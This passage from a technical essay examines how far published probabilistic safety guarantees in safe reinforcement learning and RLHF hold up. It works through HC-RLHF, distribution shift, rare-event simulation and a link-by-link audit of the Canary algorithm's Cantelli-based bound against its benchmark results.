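Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the design to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which limits the average harm score from a learned cost model. During training, HC-RLHF limits this average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so that the candidate has some room to spare. It then scores m answers to held-out prompts and returns the model only if

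mean score + t·s/√m ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t the quantile of Student's t distribution for the chosen confidence.

With β = 0.1 and a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the candidates in all 30 trials passed the test, and none was unsafe on a large separate data set. By the zero-failure rule, this result shows with 95% confidence that the method returns an unsafe model at most 9.5% of the time, just inside the permitted 10%. In another experiment, with one run for each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

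As with Safe RLHF, the guarantee covers only the average score. The limit of zero also may not mark the boundary between harmful and harmless answers. Safe RLHF trains its cost model to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below, but Chittepu and colleagues left out that part of the training and used only comparisons between answers. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so they don't determine where zero falls.

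The t-test assumes that the average score is normally distributed, an assumption that can be badly wrong if the test set happens to contain none of the rare, very harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for bounded scores. A developer who wants to limit the probability of a harmful answer can have reviewers count the harmful answers the model gives to fresh prompts. If they find none among 2,995 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the model answers at most 0.1% of such prompts harmfully, provided the reviewers are right.

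### When deployment differs from the test

All these guarantees hold for the distribution that produced the test runs. GS and colleagues measured how quickly a guarantee can stop applying. They took a frozen policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal and added noise to the robot's sensors or actions, scaled to the range of each quantity. Each row of the table summarises 10,000 runs, and a run fails if the robot misses the goal or exceeds the safety budget.

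| Condition | Missed the goal | Exceeded the safety budget | Failed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 10% normal noise on actions | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 5% uniform noise on sensors | 18.2% | 8.2% | 25.2% | 26.2% |
| 5% normal noise on sensors | 31.0% | 11.2% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| 10% normal noise on sensors | 62.0% | 15.2% | 67.4% | 68.5% |

The policy passes a 5% limit without noise, and noise on its actions hardly affects it. But with 5% normal noise on the sensors, it fails 13 times as often as without noise, so a tester who tried only the first two conditions might wrongly conclude that it is robust.

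A tester can still bound the failure probability under new conditions if there is a known limit on how much they differ from the test conditions. If no kind of run is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure probability at most doubles. Testers can seldom establish such a limit when they test in a simulator. Even if the simulator gets the probability of any event wrong by at most 0.0001 at each step, these errors can add 5 percentage points to the failure probability over 500 steps.

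Tests on real machines avoid this problem, but they are often not independent, like the evenings within one spell of weather in the running example. If the weather determines whether a robot fails, 2,995 runs without a failure over 30 days support an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, not 0.1%.

A policy can also cause the shift itself. In the simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the pedestrian moves away from the car, so a new driving plan changes the pedestrian's path. When the planner kept using an old radius of about 0.54, the share of real paths inside the tube fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. Leaving the tube does not always lead to a collision. In a second study, with drones that had learned to avoid one another, no method caused a collision.

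Their repair collects fresh runs after every update, 1,000 in the car study, and widens the radius by the most that the next update could change the pedestrian's path. The radius settled at about 0.78 and the tube kept its coverage. But the repair requires knowing how strongly the pedestrian can react. If a deviation in the pedestrian's position can grow by 10% per step, the bound on the change over 50 steps is about 23 times larger than if deviations do not grow. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AdaptNC, a method that adjusts its bounds online, guarantees only the long-run average rate of misses, so it can miss often just after a change.

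### Harms too rare to count

When 3 million clean runs are impractical, a tester can use importance sampling, which makes failures more common in simulation and then corrects for this with the same reweighting that Prinster and colleagues use. In the running example, standard normal demand exceeds a margin of 4.753 with probability 10⁻⁶. The tester instead draws demand from a normal distribution centred on 4.753, so about half of the draws exceed the margin, and weights each draw by its density under the true distribution divided by its density under the shifted one. About 540 draws then estimate the probability with a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 100 million for direct simulation.

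The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails when demand falls below −4.753. The true failure probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶, but draws centred on +4.753 will practically never reach that region. The tester gets an estimate of 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of only 10%.

In another method, splitting, the tester saves simulations that have come close to a failure and restarts many copies from there. If a failure requires six stages, each with probability 0.1, then in the ideal case about 5,400 runs per stage estimate the 10⁻⁶ failure probability equally well. The tester needs a good measure of closeness to failure. If a sensor fails without warning, there is no intermediate stage to restart from.

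Both methods also take the probabilities of rare disturbances from the simulator, and there are usually few real data to check them against. If the simulator assumes normally distributed disturbances and the real ones have heavier tails, the estimate can be far too low, as in the earlier Student t example. More simulated runs would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this bias.

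## How to check a published safety guarantee, link by link

A reader with a paper and its code can work out how much of the published guarantee applies to the program that produced the results. This mostly means writing out the full claim, listing what changed in the implementation, and putting the experiment's numbers into the theorem.

### The procedure

A safety guarantee has four parts. The event is what must not happen, such as the total cost exceeding a limit. The probability is the highest chance of that event the guarantee allows, together with any separate confidence level. The horizon is the period the guarantee covers, which may be one step, one run or all of training. The distribution describes the starting states, noise and other conditions that produce the runs.

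Leaving out one part of a guarantee, such as whether it applies to each step or to the whole run, can change its meaning. *RECREG* (2026) describes a method that hands control to a backup policy when it cannot verify that an action is safe enough. Its "step-wise" guarantee is that if the backup policy takes over after the action chosen at step t, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most ε_t. If ε_t were 0.1% at every step, a run of 500 steps could still become unsafe with a probability of up to 39%. By contrast, the main safety theorem in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) covers all steps jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the initial states are safe and that the safety function changes no faster than a known rate.

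The distribution is easy to overlook because a theorem may refer to it only through an expectation. In the humanoid experiments of Mestres and colleagues, it consists of simulated runs with random disturbances, friction and sensor errors, so even a perfect theorem would cover the real robot only as far as the simulator represents it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that most methods that use a model of the system give strict guarantees, while model-free methods give probabilistic ones. For a strict guarantee, the reader should list the model among the conditions.

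The next step is to list every change between the claim and the running program, including those found only in an appendix or a configuration file. Each change is a safe approximation, a relaxation, a heuristic approximation or an estimate from data. A chain of safe approximations preserves the guarantee. Estimates with valid confidence bounds also preserve it, though their risks of error add up.

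A safe approximation cannot restore a guarantee that an earlier relaxation or heuristic step lost, because it is safe only relative to the problem it replaces. But if the earlier step's error has a proven limit, the reader can add that limit to the claim, or check whether the program tightened its constraint by at least that much, as Mestres and colleagues suggest for their own bound.

The reader should then put the constants from the experiments into the theorem. The important ones are usually the discount factor, the step size, the number of samples, and any assumed limit on a norm, a slope or the noise. This check showed that the aircraft controller used 50 scenarios when its rule required 19,497.

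*SafeExplorer* (2026) includes a check of this kind in its appendix. The method trains a main policy while a recovery policy intervenes near danger. One theorem bounds the difference between the reward during training and the reward of the main policy alone, and the bound depends on how often the main policy leaves a safe region. For a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, the difference fell from about 1,750 to a small positive value after 16 million steps. According to the appendix, the theorem does not imply that the difference vanishes.

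Finally, the reader states the strongest claim that the remaining links support. This usually takes two sentences, one for the proof and one for the measurements, because the two rarely cover the same event.

### From Cantelli's inequality to the Canary code

*Constrained Policy Optimization with Cantelli-Bounded Value-at-Risk* (Tangri and Calliess, May 2026) extends CPO from average costs to a true chance constraint. In September 2026, Tangri and Calliess revised the paper, retitled it *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, and named the algorithm Canary. The check below uses the revised version except where the May version is specified.

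Let C be the total cost of an episode and ℓ its limit. The aim is

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

The event is a total cost above ℓ, the permitted probability is 2% in all the revised experiments, and the horizon is one episode without discounting. The distribution is that of the policy's own episodes in a simulator. Five steps lead from this constraint to the code:

| Step | Kind | Proven limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
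| Constrain the mean and variance of C instead of its tail | safe approximation | none needed |
| Predict both from the current policy's data | heuristic | Theorem 4.1 |
| Make the predictions linear in the network's weights | heuristic | none |
| Estimate the averages from sampled runs and learned networks | estimate | none |
| Drop a condition when no permitted update can meet it | relaxation | none for the chance constraint |

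With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of C, the first step gives two conditions:

μ ≤ ℓ and B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0.

For ε = 0.02, the second condition requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations from the limit. If ℓ = 150 and σ = 7, the highest mean below the limit that meets this condition is 101. A mean of 199 also meets it, because squaring removes the sign, but at least 98% of episodes would then exceed the limit. The first condition rules out means above the limit. By Cantelli's inequality, every policy whose true mean and variance meet both conditions satisfies the chance constraint.

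Canary predicts a new policy's mean and variance in the same way as CPO predicts average cost. It adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, which allows it to predict the average of C² as well as that of C. Theorem 4.1 limits how large B can be for a new policy that meets the predicted conditions:

B(π′) ≤ K · [(1/ε − 1)α₂ + 2ℓα₁ + (2α₁/ε)(μ + α₁/(1 − γ_c))], where K = √(2δ) · γ_c/(1 − γ_c)².

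Here μ is the current policy's mean cost, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and δ is the size of the trust region. The quantities α₁ and α₂ are the largest average advantages for cost and squared cost.

A limit on B implies a weaker limit on probability. With σ = 7 and a mean below the limit, an excess of 900 in B would raise the guaranteed upper limit on the violation probability from 2% to 3.2%. But the experiments use γ_c = 1, which makes K infinite, so the theorem allows a violation of any size.

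Lowering γ_c to 0.99 would make K about 1,400. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, ℓ = 150 and μ = 100, the permitted excess would then be about 28 million. If the new policy's mean were also 100, its standard deviation could exceed 760, while Cantelli's condition allows about 7. The constraint would also apply to discounted cost, so it would concern a different event. The May version includes a formula for choosing δ that keeps the worst-case violation probability below a chosen level. At γ_c = 1 the formula gives δ = 0, so the policy could never change.

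Tangri and Calliess state that their bounds leave out errors in estimating advantages and expected costs from sampled runs. An appendix shows that the code's estimate of B from N episodes is too low by σ²/(εN) on average. With 20 episodes and ε = 0.02, this is 2.5σ², or about 5% of the variance term, a small error in the unsafe direction. A batch that contains none of the rare, high-cost episodes can cause a much larger underestimate.

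Canary then chooses among three kinds of update, called tiers. If a step inside the trust region can meet both linearised conditions, Canary takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If a step can meet only the condition on the mean, Canary minimises B and ignores reward. If no step can meet the condition on the mean, it minimises the mean cost. Tangri and Calliess state that none of these tiers guarantees a policy that satisfies the chance constraint.

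They do prove that an update from the first two tiers cannot produce a policy whose mean and variance alone prove it unsafe, provided σ is at least 7Kα₁ at ε = 0.02. If K is infinite, this condition can hold only if α₁ is zero. Even if the condition held, the result would leave a wide gap. For ℓ = 150 and σ = 7, a mean of 101 or less proves the policy safe and a mean above 151 proves it unsafe, but between those values the mean and variance cannot settle the question.

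### What the benchmarks measured

The revised experiments include 30 training runs of each method in each of three simulated environments. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run forward with limited energy. PointGoal is a navigation task. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid where ice carries a lower average penalty than deep snow but occasionally causes a slip with a large penalty.

A training run counts as safe if at most 2% of the episodes in the second half of training exceeded the cost limit. Canary met this criterion in 82 of 90 runs (26 of 30 in PointGoal and 56 of 60 in the other two environments combined). CVaR-CPO, which constrains CVaR with the same kind of update, also met it in 26 of 30 PointGoal runs.

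CPPO, which penalises CVaR, did much worse, even though it was the only method that Tangri and Calliess tuned by search. In IcyLake, all 12 settings they tried gave violation probabilities of 32% to 37%. In EcoAnt, CPPO with its best setting still violated the limit about twice as often as permitted.

Every Canary run in EcoAnt and PointGoal ended with the estimated B above zero, so these results do not come from satisfying Cantelli's condition. The median distance between the mean and the limit was 6.1 standard deviations in one environment and 5.0 in the other, short of the required seven. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation probabilities of at most 2.6% and 3.8%, while the observed rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. The policies stayed below 2% because their costs had much thinner tails than the worst case, and the proof does not assume thin tails.

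The safety criterion also averages over many different policies. Tangri and Calliess measured how much the violation probability varies by dividing the second half of training into 12 equal blocks. A run with no violations in the first 11 blocks and a 20% violation rate in the last would average 1.7% and still count as safe. With only 30 runs per environment, the four failures in PointGoal are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28% for new training runs.

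Two sentences survive the check:

- Proved: if a policy's true mean cost is at least seven true standard deviations below the limit, at most 2% of its episodes exceed the limit.
- Observed: in 82 of 90 training runs across three simulated environments, at most 2% of episodes in the second half of training exceeded the limit.

The proved sentence is true of any policy, whether or not Canary trained it, and the observed sentence doesn't establish anything definite about the last policy from any run. Testing that last policy on 2,000 fresh episodes would provide the missing evidence. If at most 29 episodes exceeded the limit, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 2%. A policy with a true violation rate of 1.1% would pass this test about 94% of the time.

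### What the words in titles and abstracts may cover

Tangri and Calliess describe their method in the abstract of the May version as "achieving zero constraint violations during training in feasible environments". The evidence was five training runs per setting. In the EcoAnt experiment with no violations, the constraint allowed the robot to run out of energy in 10% of episodes, and the battery was large enough for training to start safely. The revised version, which used more runs and a 2% limit, reports that eight runs missed the target.

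A claim of zero violations can also depend on a confidence level. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle, and a theorem in the paper holds with overall probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires certain estimates to be accurate, and δ includes the risk that they are not.

A safety guarantee means little without its assumptions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers "formal safety guarantees during both training and deployment", but only if the safety filter is perfect, a condition stated in the same sentence. The filter checks every action before the system carries it out, so a user still has to show that the filter in the code is good enough.

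"Provably safe" may refer to a narrower event than a reader expects. *SafeAdapt* (2026), subtitled "Provably Safe Policy Updates in Deep Reinforcement Learning", proves in one result that if a state has n safe actions and their combined probability exceeds n/(n + 1), the most probable action must be safe. This is a valid safe approximation for a policy that always takes its most probable action. A policy that samples its actions could still choose an unsafe one almost 10% of the time when there are nine safe actions. The condition also becomes very strict as n grows, requiring a combined probability above 99% for 99 safe actions.

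"With high probability" usually means with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The reader needs to know whether this probability covers one update or all of them. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), an earlier paper on RSGF-RL, proves that the next policy satisfies a constraint with arbitrarily high probability if the learner uses enough episodes and a suitable step size. The risks of successive updates add up. At 0.1% per update, the union bound over 6,000 updates is 600%, which guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee for all of them would require a risk of about 0.00017% per update.

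"Reliably satisfies" has no agreed technical meaning. It could describe 82 of 90 runs, an average over runs, or a curve that stays below a line in a figure. A reader should treat it as a claim about experiments and look for the number of runs, the criterion for success and the policy that the researchers tested.

### When the usual defence is adequate

Researchers can reasonably answer that theory is useful even when the final program falls outside it, partly because theory guides the design, as in Canary's use of means and variances. Suppose a batch contains 100 episodes, 1% of episodes exceed the limit, and ε is 2%. On average, one episode provides information to a method that counts violations, and two to a method that uses CVaR. If every episode has some cost, all 100 provide information about the mean and variance. Tangri and Calliess prove, under further assumptions, that the relative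 variance of each method's estimates is inversely proportional to these numbers. They acknowledge that the advantage disappears when costs are rare.

This is a sound reason to expect Canary to learn more efficiently, and its results against CPPO are consistent with that. But this reasoning does not establish a violation probability, so it adequately defends the algorithm but does not support a claim that the trained policy is safe.

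Another defence is that the paper discloses the limits. Mestres and colleagues mention unmet assumptions in the introduction's list of contributions, directly after describing the robot experiments, and point to the section that explains them. Their abstract also includes the estimator bias in its description of the safety bound. Such a disclosure is adequate when it is specific enough to show which conclusions no longer follow. A reader could not learn from a general remark that practice involves approximations that a bound has become infinite.

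The argument that observed safety is much better than the proven bounds guarantee depends on how the researchers measured it. A valid test of the final policy under realistic conditions is enough to support the argument when the permitted violation rate is 2% or 10%, but a few thousand runs without a failure cannot rule out a one-in-a-million harm.

A loose bound can still be useful. If a policy's mean cost is known to be 6.1 standard deviations below the limit, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that costs exceed the limit at most 2.6% of the time for any distribution of costs, even if the actual rate is 0.2%. But when K is infinite, Theorem 4.1 gives no number to compare with the observed rate, so good results cannot show that the theorem was merely loose.
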